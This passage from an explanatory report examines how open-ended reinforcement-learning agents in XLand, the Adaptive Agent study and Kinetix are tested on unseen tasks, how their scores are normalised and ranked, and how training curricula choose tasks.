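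Even under a stricter rule, test games would contain facts the agent had met in training. For example, Stooke and colleagues kept hide and seek out of training, but the agent played games in which it had to see the other player while that player pursued some other goal. If it then does well as the seeker, it has applied a familiar goal in a new contest. That is generalisation, but a smaller step than learning what seeking means from scratch.

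### XLand's probe tasks

Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 probe tasks by hand and kept them out of training, because a low score on a generated task does not show which ability the agent lacked. In Stop Rolling, a sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent must keep it off the floor at the bottom without holding it. In Make Follow, the co-player follows the agent, which must lead it onto a particular floor. Stay Where You Spawn rewards the agent for staying where it starts.

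Some probes come in pairs. In Object Permanence, the agent sees a yellow cube on its left and a black cube on its right, but loses sight of both when it takes one of the two paths. The target is the yellow cube in one version and the black cube in the other. An agent that always went left would pass one version and fail the other, so success in both is much better evidence of memory than success in only one.

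Other probes go beyond what the training generator can produce. In training, a player can always reach a raised area by a ramp and get out of a low one. Some probes have a target on a ledge without a ramp, or a chasm the player can't escape. These tasks are fully out-of-distribution, whereas most of the 11,746 generated tasks differ from the training tasks only in how they combine the same parts.

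Stooke and colleagues also tested how the agent handles a change of goal in the middle of an episode, which never happens in training. They took 500 simple test tasks, made the episodes 50% longer, and switched the goal a third of the way through. They then compared the agent's score after the switch with its score when they also wiped its memory at the switch. Without this comparison, a low score could have meant only that the second goal was difficult.

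A probe can support a claim about a particular ability in a particular setting, but the 42 tasks cannot show how often the agent would succeed across the space because they are not a random sample. Some ideas appear several times, with five versions of XRPS and three of Stop Rolling, so they count for more in any average over the set. Some tasks are also based on games that people already know, such as king of the hill and football, and an agent may be weak at other kinds of task.

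### Test sets for the Adaptive Agent and Kinetix

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* again used both kinds of test. The Adaptive Agents Team drew 1,000 test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, without XLand's balancing. The worlds are new, and the team discarded any game whose goal and rules together matched a training game. The goal will usually still be familiar, because a goal in XLand 2.0 is a single relation and there are only several hundred of them. The test tasks therefore differ from the training tasks mainly in their set of rules and in the world where the agent has to discover them.

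A sample of this kind can be used to estimate how the agent performs across the training distribution. If the 1,000 tasks are independent, the estimated share on which the agent improves has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The sample does not show how the agent performs on tasks that the generator rarely makes.

The team wrote 58 probe tasks, 30 for one player and 28 for two. Nearly all the training tasks involve lifting, but in Push, Don't Lift, two hidden rules destroy any object the player picks up, so the player has to discover that it can push cubes with its body. Another probe, Wrong Pair Disappears, is the black-cube puzzle described earlier, which also has two hidden rules.

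The team also used the probe tasks to choose the hyperparameters, the settings of the training procedure, for their best agent. They ranked candidate agents by their probe scores and chose settings based on the ranking. No agent trained on the probes, but because the published agent's settings were chosen this way, its probe scores may somewhat overstate how well it generalises. The 1,000 sampled tasks are a cleaner test because they played no part in the ranking.

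The main test in *Kinetix* is a set of 74 hand-designed levels in the same three sizes as the training tasks. Some recreate standard problems from robotics and control, such as a walker, a hopper and a lunar lander. Others, including a pinball table and a catapult, are new. The agent does not train on any of these levels, but the training generator uses the same parts and could in principle produce all of them.

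A program that attaches shapes at random could in principle build something close to a two-legged walker with workable joints, but it would hardly ever do so. This report's definition of out-of-distribution includes tasks that the generator would produce only extremely rarely, so some of the 74 levels qualify. Success on them is evidence that practice on random contraptions carries over to machines that people find meaningful, but it is not evidence about problems that the building blocks cannot express.

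The developers also tested their agents on 1,000 randomly generated levels of each size. Results on these levels show whether an agent is learning to handle the training distribution at all, which is useful when its scores on the handmade levels are low.

| Test set | Tasks | How the designers chose them | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand, generated | 11,746 | Generator, with equal numbers of each kind of game | Breadth across the chosen kinds of game |
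| XLand, probes | 42 | By hand, some impossible in training | Particular abilities |
| Adaptive Agent, sampled | 1,000 | Random draw from the training distribution | Typical performance on new tasks of the same sort |
| Adaptive Agent, probes | 58 | By hand | Particular kinds of adaptation |
| Kinetix, handmade | 74 | By hand, within the generator's range | Transfer from random tasks to meaningful ones |
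| Kinetix, random | 1,000 per size | Random draw from the generator | Competence on the training distribution |

### Why neither the average nor the worst case works

An average of raw rewards gives the most weight to the tasks that offer the most points. Suppose the best possible policy earns 890 of XLand's 900 points for staying near a cube beside the starting position, but only 50 for holding a pyramid that an opponent keeps taking away. One agent scores 800 and 0 on these tasks, and another scores 600 and 50. The first agent has the higher average, 400 against 325, although it fails the pyramid task completely and the second agent plays it perfectly.

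Dividing each reward by the best possible reward for that task puts the tasks on a common scale. The averages become 0.45 for the first agent and 0.84 for the second. But an average can hide failures in a large test set. If 20 of 1,000 tasks require an agent to build a ramp and it can never do so, its average falls by no more than 0.02. Stooke and colleagues considered this a serious fault because they wanted few outright failures.

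The opposite approach is to judge an agent by its worst task. This has a basis in game theory, because an agent's average over any mix of tasks cannot be lower than its score on the worst one. But a single impossible task gives every agent a score of 0, so the measure cannot distinguish a very capable agent from one that never moves. A few per cent of the tasks in XLand's test set are impossible. Most of these require an opponent to hold an object or stand on a certain floor, which the agent cannot force. In one, a rare fault in the physics simulation puts the object out of reach.

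### The reference score

To put rewards on a common scale, one needs the best possible reward for each task, and nobody knows it. Stooke and colleagues replaced it with the best result that a collection of known agents can guarantee. An example with two known agents, P and Q, and two possible co-players, X and Y, shows how this works. The numbers are the average rewards for one goal:

| | Against X | Against Y |
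|---|---|---|
| P | 600 | 200 |
| Q | 300 | 500 |

P guarantees a reward of only 200, because it may meet Y, while Q guarantees 300. Choosing between them at random can guarantee a higher expected reward than either alone. If P plays the episode with probability 1/3 and Q with probability 2/3, the expected reward is (1/3) × 600 + (2/3) × 300 = 400 against X and (1/3) × 200 + (2/3) × 500 = 400 against Y. No other mixture guarantees more. Game theorists call such a solution a Nash equilibrium, since neither side can gain by changing its own mixture, and 400 is the value of the game.

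The general definition has three steps. For a policy π and a goal *g*,

perf(π, *g*) = the lowest average reward of π, over all mixtures of co-players and their goals

norm(*g*) = the highest perf that any mixture of the known agents reaches

score(π, *g*) = perf(π, *g*) / norm(*g*)

The first line averages over worlds. In the example, norm(*g*) is 400, so P has a normalised score of 200/400 = 0.5 and Q has 300/400 = 0.75. An agent from the known collection cannot score above 1, because the mixture that sets the reference could have consisted of that agent alone.

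During training, Stooke and colleagues added each generation's best agent to the collection for the validation set, so the reference rose as the agents improved. This gave later generations a higher target, but it also meant that a score of 0.8 could reflect different levels of performance in different generations. For the test set, they therefore kept both the co-players and the reference scores fixed.

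### From scores to a ranking

Stooke and colleagues order each agent's long list of normalised scores from worst to best and take the score at every whole percentile from 0 (the worst score) to 50 (the median), which gives 51 numbers. They compare agents by Pareto dominance, which means that one agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at all 51 percentiles and strictly better at one or more.

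Three agents on a test of ten tasks show its effect. Agent A scores 0.5 on every task. B scores 1 on seven tasks and 0 on three. C scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on six. With ten tasks, the 10th percentile can be taken as the lowest score, the 20th as the second lowest, and so on:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0th percentile | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10th percentile | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20th percentile | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
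| 30th percentile | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 40th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 50th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Share of tasks with any reward | 100% | 70% | 40% |

B has a higher mean than A, but the rule does not rank them because A is ahead up to the 30th percentile and B is ahead from the 40th. The choice between an agent that is mediocre at everything and one that is excellent at most things but useless at the rest depends on what the agent is for. Both A and B beat C, whose four perfect scores all lie above the median, where they do not count.

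Comparing agents percentile by percentile keeps impossible tasks from distorting the result. If 5% of tasks are impossible, every agent scores zero at the lowest percentiles, so the comparison depends only on the remaining ones.

Training requires choosing between agents, so a rule that often ranks neither above the other is awkward in practice. To compare agents within a generation, Stooke and colleagues used only the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of their scores. They replaced one agent with a copy of another if the other was no worse at any of the three percentiles and its total was more than 1% higher. They chose the agent that would teach the next generation by a single number, which was the share of tasks with any reward in the first two generations and the 10th percentile after that. They would have chosen A over B by either number.

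### What normalised percentiles can hide

A normalised score depends on the strength of the reference agents. The fixed references for the XLand test came from older, weaker agents, so a new agent could exceed them, and the final agent's median score was 112%. How far it was from perfect play is unknown. For example, if the reference on a task is 300 points and the best possible policy would earn 800, an agent that earns 336 points has a normalised score of 112% but only 42% of the points possible.

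This also makes it risky to compare scores on different kinds of task. The final agent had higher normalised scores on competitive games than on cooperative ones. This could mean that it was better at competition, or that the older agents were especially poor at it. Stooke and colleagues are careful to describe the pattern as a larger improvement over the older agents.

Nothing above the median affects the ranking, so the measure does not capture progress confined to the better half of an agent's tasks. Suppose a fourth agent, D, scores 0.5 on six of the ten tasks and 1 on the other four. It does at least as well as A on every task and twice as well on four of them, but the two rank equally because their percentiles from 0 to 50 are identical. Stooke and colleagues cut the list at the median so that narrow expertise could not compensate for widespread failure.

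The percentiles compare positions in a sorted list, so they do not track individual tasks. Suppose an agent fails only tasks 1, 2 and 3, and after more training fails only tasks 9 and 10. This counts as an improvement under the rule, although the agent can no longer solve tasks 9 and 10. To notice the loss, a researcher has to compare the scores task by task.

Each score also still involves some averaging, because the formula takes the mean reward over worlds before it compares goals. Where several worlds share a goal, an agent that earns full reward in half of them and none in the other half gets the same score for that goal as one that earns half the reward in each.

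Finally, the percentiles depend on which test tasks the designers choose. Suppose an agent scores 0.2 on every fully competitive game and 0.9 on everything else. Its 10th percentile is 0.2 if competitive games make up 12% of the test, but 0.9 if they make up 8%. The mean would also shift, but only from about 0.82 to 0.84. A low percentile can be much more sensitive than the mean to the mix of test tasks when the agent's failures are concentrated in one kind of task.

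### Participation

Participation is the share of tasks on which the agent earns any reward. It is the most direct measure of outright failure, and it needs no reference score. The percentiles also show participation, since an agent whose score first rises above zero at the *k*th percentile earns reward on roughly (100 − *k*)% of the tasks.

Participation is a low standard, because an agent needs to meet its goal for only one time step, or about 0.13 seconds (900 steps represent two minutes). An agent that accidentally knocks a sphere past the right pyramid counts the same as one that puts it there and guards it. After two generations of training, an XLand agent participated in 91% of the test tasks, but its 10th percentile score was only 23% of the reference.

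An agent can also earn reward on some tasks by doing nothing, because the test set excludes only goals that are true in every possible state. Participation figures are therefore easier to interpret when compared with those of an agent that stands still on the same tasks.

Participation is still a useful measure when an agent participates in nearly every task, because the few exceptions can be examined one at a time. Stooke and colleagues did this for their final agent and found that every generated test task on which it earned no reward was impossible. They also list participation for each of the 42 probes, but impossibility does not explain all the failures there.

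### Fixed ceilings and fine-tuned agents

XLand has one reference score that does not depend on any agent, which is the upper limit of 900 points in 900 time steps. The final agent averaged 585 points on the probe tasks, so Stooke and colleagues could say that it reached at least 65% of the best possible average. The true percentage must be higher, because even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects. This guaranteed minimum is easier to interpret than 112% of an older agent's score, but it is still based on an average that includes the probe tasks on which the agent scored nothing.

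In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team instead used a copy of their agent, fine-tuned on the test tasks, as the reference. They recorded the highest reward it earned in a single trial, given anywhere from one to 13 trials. An agent's score is its own reward divided by this number. Because the reference agent has practised extensively on these exact tasks, it sets a more demanding standard than a collection of older agents. Scores above 1 are still possible, because the measurements are noisy and an agent may be better than the reference agent.

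Dividing an agent's points by those of an agent fine-tuned on the task overstates performance when fine-tuning fails. If the best policy would earn 200 points but the fine-tuned agent earns only 10, an agent that earns 8 gets a score of 0.8. The score can therefore be high even when both agents share a weakness, for example because they have the same kind of network.

### Scoring the last trial

The Adaptive Agent gets several trials at each task, and the team counted only the last one. Suppose one agent earns 60 points in each of three trials, while another experiments for two trials without any reward and then earns 120. The second agent has found the better solution, which its last-trial score reflects, even though the first has the larger total, 180 against 120.

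The agent is told in advance how many trials it will have, and it may explore more freely when many are left. The team therefore ran separate tests with 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials, wiping the agent's memory between tests. The score with one trial measures zero-shot generalisation, and any rise in score with more trials measures in-context adaptation. The agent had trained with at most six trials, so the tests with 8 and 13 also show whether it can use more attempts than it had in training.

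Last-trial scores don't measure how an agent performs in earlier trials. An agent that breaks something in each of its first seven trials and succeeds in the eighth gets the same score as one that succeeds from the second trial onwards. This hardly matters in a simulation that resets, but for a machine whose early mistakes were expensive, the total score over all trials would be a better guide.

### The 20th percentile

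To summarise many tasks in one number, the team usually reported the median or the 20th percentile of the scores. A 20th percentile of 0.5 means the agent scores at least 0.5 on 80% of the tasks. A single number can rank any two agents unless they tie, and these percentiles reward breadth more than a mean does.

The 20th percentile describes only one point of the distribution, so it can hide differences between agents. In the earlier example, A has a 20th percentile of 0.5, while B and C both have 0, although B solves seven tasks and C only four. It can also hide failures in the lowest fifth of tasks. An agent that fails completely on 19% of its tasks and is perfect on the others has a 20th percentile of 1. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that its findings hold across a range of percentiles, which makes them less likely to depend on the one chosen. It also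 warns against comparing scores between its experiments, because the experiments differ in ways such as network size and training length.

### Solve rate

Scoring is simpler in Kinetix, where an attempt succeeds if the green shape touches the blue one. *Kinetix* therefore uses the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which requires no reference agent. The agent sees the full state, so missing information cannot explain a low solve rate.

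The solve rate does not distinguish between a quick solution and one that takes the whole episode, and it gives no credit for coming close. An average solve rate of 50% across levels could come from an agent that always solves half of the levels, or from one that solves every level half of the time. The developers publish separate results for each level, so readers can tell these cases apart.

Some of the randomly generated levels may be unsolvable. If only 600 of 1,000 levels were solvable, the highest possible success rate would be 60%. A rising success rate on a fixed set of levels still shows that the agent is learning, but it is unknown how close the agent is to the highest possible rate.

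In one experiment, the developers deliberately made every level impossible to solve, so they used a different measure because the solve rate would always have been zero. They put a machine in the middle of each level and fixed the blue shape out of reach above it, at a random horizontal position. The best the agent could do was steer the machine underneath the shape. The agent had 64 time steps to move the machine into place. The developers then recorded the machine's position for another 64 steps and compared it with the shape's position, using 2,000 levels for each type of machine. The correlation between the two positions shows whether the agent can move an unfamiliar machine in a chosen direction, even if it could not complete a full task with it.

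### Comparison with people

Comparing an agent with human players puts its results in familiar terms and does not require an estimate of the best possible score. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 100 people played the 30 single-player probe tasks after completing 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and game mechanics. Because people remember tasks they have played, each player attempted each task only once, with 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials. The team gave every player a different order of tasks and kept similar tasks apart, so that lessons from one task would not systematically help with another. Technical problems spoiled 3.4% of the 3,000 attempts, leaving about 19 players for each combination of task and number of trials.

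The people and the agent were not tested under equal conditions. People saw an image of 800 by 600 pixels, while the agent saw one of 96 by 72. People could also read the goal and the visible rules for as long as they liked before each trial. But some reported a lag between their actions and the response on the screen, which may have lowered their scores. The agent had trained for 100 billion time steps in XLand, while the people had 23 practice tasks and a lifetime of experience with objects.

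To allow for the lag, the team also divided each group's scores by that group's own highest score. This removes any constant handicap, but also any real difference in skill. If people improved from 0.3 to 0.6 and the agent from 0.5 to 1.0, both would appear to rise from 0.5 to 1. The adjusted scores can therefore support a claim that people and the agent need a similar number of attempts to approach their own best level on these 30 tasks, but not a claim about which plays better.

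## How training tasks are selected from a space too large to cover

A few thousand tasks are enough to test an agent, but training takes hundreds of thousands. Because an agent learns little from most randomly generated tasks, researchers use a curriculum, a rule that decides which tasks the agent trains on as its ability changes. Stooke and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of XLand tasks did not produce a generally capable agent, and much of their training system is designed to choose better tasks.

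### Why random tasks teach so little

Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they earn more reward than the agent expected. If every attempt at a task earns nothing, or every attempt earns the full reward, the agent soon expects that result and no attempt stands out as better than the others. The agent learns most from tasks on which its results vary with its actions.

*Kinetix* reports that most randomly generated physics levels are either trivial or unsolvable, and that unsolvable levels seem to become more common as the number of parts grows. Agents trained on unselected levels still improved on the handmade test levels, but on large levels they did worse than a policy that picks actions at random.

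The set of useful tasks also changes during training. Carrying a sphere up a ramp may be impossible for an agent early in training, instructive later, and eventually routine. Even a well-chosen fixed list of tasks would therefore become less useful as the agent improves.

### XLand's filter

Stooke and colleagues call their method dynamic task generation. A generator proposes tasks of the same kinds as those in the validation set, and a filter decides which of them the agent trains on. To judge a proposal, the system runs ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control policy that acts at random. It keeps the task only if all of the following hold:

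- The task is unsolved. The share of episodes in which the agent earns more than *s* points is below *a*.
- The agent beats the random policy. The share of episodes in which it does so by more than *d* points is above *b*.
- The random policy does badly. Its average reward is below *c*.

The paper's example thresholds are *s* = 450, *a* = 0.1, *d* = 2, *b* = 0.9 and *c* = 5, on XLand's scale of 0 to 900 points. Over ten episodes, the agent must therefore never earn more than 450 points and must beat the random policy every time.

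Take an invented task in which the agent has to bring a purple sphere to a yellow pyramid at the top of a ramp. The random policy earns 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 12, 0, 0 and 2 points, an average of 2. The filter's decision then depends on how far the agent's training has progressed:

| | Early in training | Midway | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's rewards | 0, 0, 0, 45, 0, 0, 30, 0, 0, 0 | 40, 85, 120, 60, 210, 35, 150, 95, 300, 70 | 480, 350, 510, 420, 390, 465, 440, 500, 370, 430 |
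| Episodes above 450 points (must be 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Episodes that beat the random policy by more than 2 (must be 10) | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Random policy's average (must be below 5) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision | Reject, too hard | Accept | Reject, too easy |

The filter uses the random policy to detect tasks on which the reward hardly depends on skill. If the sphere started beside the pyramid, the random policy would earn far more than 5 points and the filter would reject the task. Stooke and colleagues note that an earlier version of the agent could be used as the control policy instead, which would show whether the agent had recently improved or got worse at the task.

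Ten episodes give only a rough estimate. An agent that beats the random policy in 90% of its episodes has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of doing so ten times in a row, so under these thresholds the filter would reject such a task about two times in three. This matters little in a space as large as XLand, because the generator can always produce another task.

### Populations that adjust the thresholds

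Thresholds that help an agent early in training can hold it back later. For example, if the filter accepts only tasks on which the agent always beats the random policy, the agent never practises those it solves only occasionally. Stooke and colleagues therefore used population-based training. They trained several agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds, and replaced the less successful agents with more successful ones.

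The agents began with more permissive settings than those in the example above. The filter treated a task as solved only if all ten episodes earned more than 375 points, and the agent had to beat the random policy by 7.5 points in only one episode. The limit on the random policy's average started at 0. An average cannot be below 0, so this limit would reject every task if read literally, and the rule was presumably that the random policy must earn nothing.

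After the first 500 million steps, the system compared the agents' validation scores every 100 million steps. When it replaced a weaker agent with a stronger one, it copied the stronger agent's weights, thresholds and current training tasks. It then altered each copied threshold with probability one half. For instance, it multiplied or divided the margin over the random policy by 1.2, and raised or lowered the limit on the random policy's average by 7.5 points. An agent whose altered thresholds gave it a better curriculum would tend to improve faster and be copied in turn.

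Early in training, the agent's two lucky episodes on the invented task would have satisfied the permissive starting margin, but the random policy's average of 2 points would still have exceeded the limit for that policy and ruled the task out. A single increase of 7.5 in that limit would have admitted the task.

Over the five generations of training, the selected tasks became harder. From the third generation on, the co-players were stronger, the games were more competitive and the goals offered fewer options. More facts also had to change before the agent could earn any reward. Nobody programmed this progression, but some of the increase in the co-players' strength would have happened without any filter, because each generation added a stronger player to the pool.

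### Learning from the previous generation

Each generation of XLand agents started with new networks and learned partly from the best agent of the previous generation. For the first 4 billion steps, a new agent learned from rewards as usual but was also trained to choose actions similar to this teacher's, a technique called distillation. Distillation applied only at steps where the agent had not just earned a reward, so the teacher helped it find rewarding situations but left it free to find better ways of exploiting them. The teacher also became a co-player for later generations.

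To check whether restarting was worthwhile, Stooke and colleagues kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth. The fifth overtook it with the same additional training time, so the improvement did not come from extra steps alone. The fifth generation had a fresh network, a teacher and a stronger set of co-players, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

### Self reward-play

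The filter cannot help an agent that never earns any reward, because it will reject every task as too hard. The first two generations therefore trained with self reward-play, which rewards the agent for achieving its goal and then for undoing it. If *r*ₜ is the ordinary reward at step *t*, which is 0 or 1, the agent instead receives

|*r*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁|

Self reward-play gives a reward of 1 whenever the goal becomes true or stops being true, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the goal is to be near a purple sphere. An agent that reaches the sphere at the third of eight steps and stays there gets ordinary rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, a total of 6, but earns 1 point under self reward-play. An agent that reaches the sphere, leaves and returns might get ordinary rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, a total of 4, but earns 3 points under self reward-play.

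The procedure also sets the discount factor to zero at each change, so rewards after the next change do not count. The agent therefore learns to cause that change as soon as possible.

Ordinary reward can discourage exploration in XLand because the agent's policy does not receive the reward as an input. If the agent moves an object, it may lose a reward without knowing that it had one. Self reward-play makes such changes worthwhile. However, it does not teach an agent to keep a goal satisfied, and the agent it produced earned some reward on most tasks, though often very little. Stooke and colleagues switched to ordinary reward from the third generation on.

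### The goal-attention network

XLand agents also had a network built around the structure of their goals. If a goal is "hold the purple sphere or be near the yellow one", the best policy for that goal must earn at least as much reward as the best policy for either option alone, because satisfying either option satisfies the goal.

The network uses this fact. One part processes the images and remembers what the agent has seen, without access to the goal. The goal-attention part then predicts the future reward for the whole goal and for each option separately. If the predicted reward is higher for the yellow sphere option than for the whole goal, the network shifts towards the internal state it would have if that option were its only goal. Training also adjusts the network so that its prediction for the whole goal is at least as high as for any option.

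### What each part of the XLand system contributed

Stooke and colleagues tested these methods by removing them (ablation), starting with agents trained from scratch. With both dynamic task generation and self reward-play, the agents earned some reward on 84% of the test tasks after 16 billion steps. Removing dynamic task generation, the zero discount at each change, or self reward-play altogether lowered this figure significantly. An agent trained with none of them learned no meaningful policy.

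They then ran a test that resembled the third generation. The agents trained for 20 billion steps with ordinary reward, learning from a teacher during the first 4 billion. The measure was the 10th percentile of the normalised scores:

| Change | Reported loss | Relative to |
|---|---|---|
| Replace population-based training with eight separate agents | About 20%, for the best agent | The full method |
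| Also replace the goal-attention network with a simpler one | About another 30% | Apparently the version without population-based training |
| Remove dynamic task generation | About 65% | Unclear |

The paper describes the last step as removing dynamic task generation while keeping everything else constant. This could mean that the full method loses 65% of its score without it, leaving 35%. It could also mean that the version already missing the other two parts loses 65% of its remaining score. In that case, the three losses cannot all be shares of the full method's score, because they add up to more than 100%. If each loss applies to the version before it, about 20% of the original score is left (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.35).

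On either reading, choosing the tasks mattered more than the other two parts. The advantage over truly random sampling may be larger than this comparison shows, because the generator's proposals had the same balance of game types as the test set, so even an agent trained without the filter had a carefully balanced sample.

### Prioritised level replay

The Adaptive Agent's developers adapted XLand's filter and compared it with another method. Their version uses a control policy that does nothing. It also accepts some tasks on which the agent scores lower than this policy in at least three of ten episodes, because the agent still has something to learn from them. The agent's scores must also vary, and no more than five of its ten episodes may reach 40% of the highest possible reward. The filter also requires that the idle policy not score too well, but this condition seems to have had no effect,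 because the published threshold is 1.1 times the trial's length and an agent can earn at most one point per step.

The alternative, prioritised level replay, ranks tasks against one another. Ideally the ranking would use regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a task and the reward the agent earns. If the best policy would earn 200 points and the agent earns 120, its regret is 80. An impossible task has a regret of 0, because no policy could do better. But calculating regret requires the best policy, which nobody has, so researchers estimate regret instead.

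*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* does this with the agent's prediction errors. At every step, the agent's network predicts how much reward is still to come. The error is

|*r*ₜ + γ*v*ₜ₊₁ − *v*ₜ|

where *v*ₜ is the prediction before the step, *v*ₜ₊₁ the prediction after it, and γ the discount factor. If the agent expects 50 points, earns 1 and then expects another 60, the error is about 11 when γ is close to 1. A large average error suggests that the agent has not yet mastered the task. The team used only the errors from the last trial, because surprises are normal while an agent is still exploring.

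The procedure keeps an archive of up to 1,000 tasks. Four times out of five, it draws a new task at random and measures the agent's error on it. If that error is larger than the smallest one in the archive, the new task replaces the task with the smallest error. The rest of the time, the procedure trains the agent on a task from the archive, favouring tasks with large errors and those it has not used for a long time. A task can stay in the archive indefinitely if the agent's error on it remains large.

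Prioritised level replay and the filter both clearly beat uniform sampling in the median score on the last trial, whether the agent had one trial or many. Replay did better than the filter, especially with more trials. For the same amount of computation, the filter had a slight lead early in training, but replay overtook it later. The team ran each version with only one random seed because results had varied little between seeds. The difference between the two methods is therefore less certain than their advantage over uniform sampling.

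### When prioritised replay does not help

The same approach did not work in Kinetix. The developers tried prioritised level replay and ACCEL, which also creates new tasks by making small edits to archived ones. Neither method produced an agent that solved significantly more of the medium and large handmade levels than one trained on random levels.

A poor estimate of regret is one possible reason. An agent may make large prediction errors on levels it cannot solve, and these levels then fill the archive. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) cites evidence that two common estimates, including the one the Kinetix developers used, correlate poorly with whether the agent can currently learn from a level. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also finds that existing estimates fail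 to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. It proposes a new estimate and combines it with a level generator that receives more frequent feedback while it learns. The combination consistently outperformed existing methods, with the largest gains in larger environments.

### Learnability

The method that did work in Kinetix uses a simpler measure. If *p* is the probability that the agent solves a level, the level's learnability is

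*p*(1 − *p*)

A level's learnability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate on that level. It is 0 when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Levels that the agent solves once in ten attempts and levels that it fails once in ten both have a learnability of 0.09. The formula is the variance of a result that can only be success or failure, so it measures how much the agent's results differ between attempts.

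At regular intervals, the current agent plays 12,288 randomly generated levels, and the system trains it on the 1,024 with the highest learnability until the next selection. Impossible levels drop out automatically because the agent never solves them. Trivial levels also drop out, and the results hardly changed when the developers turned off the generator's separate check for levels that solve themselves.

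Agents trained with this method solved more of the handmade levels than agents trained on random levels, at all three sizes, though their performance still fell as the levels grew. The measure also works only where success and failure are clearly distinct, as they are in Kinetix but not in XLand, where scores range from 0 to 900.

Learnability is also 0 for a level that is solvable but that the agent has never solved, whereas regret would rank that level highly. The agent will not train on it until practice on other levels makes an occasional success possible. This is sensible if easier levels lead up to it, but otherwise the agent may never get the practice it needs.

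### Curricula and the learner's condition

A curriculum can also give disappointing results because the agent has become worse at learning. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied this in Kinetix and found that prioritised level replay earned a higher return on sampled levels than random sampling. This does not directly contradict the Kinetix developers' earlier result, because the developers used a different estimate of regret and measured success on handmade levels.

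However, they found a similar weakness on large levels, where replay kept giving high priority to levels with low learnability, which the agent rarely solved. Meanwhile, the network's weights grew, and its predictions became worse at distinguishing good situations from bad. Because replay chooses levels by the errors in these predictions, a deteriorating network can also affect which levels the agent gets next.

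Obando-Ceron and colleagues then kept the curriculum the same and changed the learner. They limited the size of the network's weights and had it predict a distribution over ranges of future reward instead of a single number. Over 2 billion steps, these changes improved the results of prioritised level replay, ACCEL and learnability-based selection without any additional experience. On large levels, most of the gain came from limiting the weights. The experiments show that poor results with a curriculum can have causes other than its selection rule, although they do not prove that growing weights caused the original decline.

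### Selecting tasks inside a learned world model

All of these methods need a simulator that can produce new tasks on demand. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simulator with a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict the next image and reward after each action. The agent trains on these predictions without playing the actual game.

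The experiments used seven games from Procgen, a collection of games with generated levels that includes CoinRun. Each game had its own world model, trained on 1 million recorded steps from 200 levels, with players ranging from experts to policies acting at random. A training task consisted of a starting image from the recordings and a number of steps to simulate. Half the time, the system chose a new starting image and length at random. Otherwise it replayed an earlier combination, favouring those that had turned out better than the agent predicted.

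On new levels of the real games, these agents scored between 16% and 41% higher than agents trained on randomly chosen simulated episodes. In CoinRun, for example, their average return was 6.20, compared with 5.36 for the other agents, and in Jumper it was 5.78, compared with 4.11. Each figure is an average over three training runs. Later in training, the CoinRun curriculum moved towards longer episodes, although nobody had programmed it to.

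The results show that prioritised replay can work without a hand-built generator, though on a much smaller scale than in XLand. Each world model covered only one game, and the simulated episodes were short. A learned model can also make errors, so an episode may surprise the agent with something that would never occur in the real game. Güzel and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the simulated episodes depends on how varied the recordings are.

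### What the generator never proposes

A filter can change how often a task appears in training, but it cannot create new tasks. If the generator proposes task *x* with probability *P*(*x*) and the filter accepts it with probability *A*(*x*), the agent trains on it with a probability proportional to *P*(*x*) × *A*(*x*). When *P*(*x*) is 0, the agent never trains on *x*, however useful the task would be.

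Very rare tasks present nearly the same problem. If one random Kinetix level in a million resembled a walking robot, a system that examines 12,288 levels at a time would find one about every 81 rounds, and would train on it only if the agent could already solve it some of the time. Editing promising levels, as ACCEL does, can reach rare combinations sooner, but only by rearranging the same parts. *Kinetix* lists generating levels intelligently, rather than filtering a fixed distribution, as a challenge for future research.

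XLand's generator never produced a ledge without a ramp, so no choice of thresholds could have given the agent practice at reaching one.

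## How agents perform on unseen tasks, and after brief fine-tuning

DeepMind reports that each XLand agent in the fifth and final generation trained for 200 billion time steps, or about 845 years of play at normal speed. Each agent played 3.4 million different tasks, made from 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds, about 65 times each on average. This takes about 46 days at the 50,000 steps per second that Stooke and colleagues report. The Kinetix developers trained their agents for 5 billion steps, a fortieth as many. Both groups then tested their agents on unseen tasks, first without further training and then after brief fine-tuning on each task.

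### XLand's scores on unseen tasks

The fifth-generation agent earned some reward on 95% of the 11,746 generated test tasks. Its normalised score was 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median, where 100% is the best result that a fixed collection of older agents can guarantee. A chart in DeepMind's summary of the project gives slightly lower figures, with some reward on 94% of tasks and a median score of 110%. On the 42 handmade probe tasks, the agent averaged 585 points out of a maximum of 900.

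The second generation was the last to train with self reward-play. Its results show what the agents learned afterwards:

| | Generation 2 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile score | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

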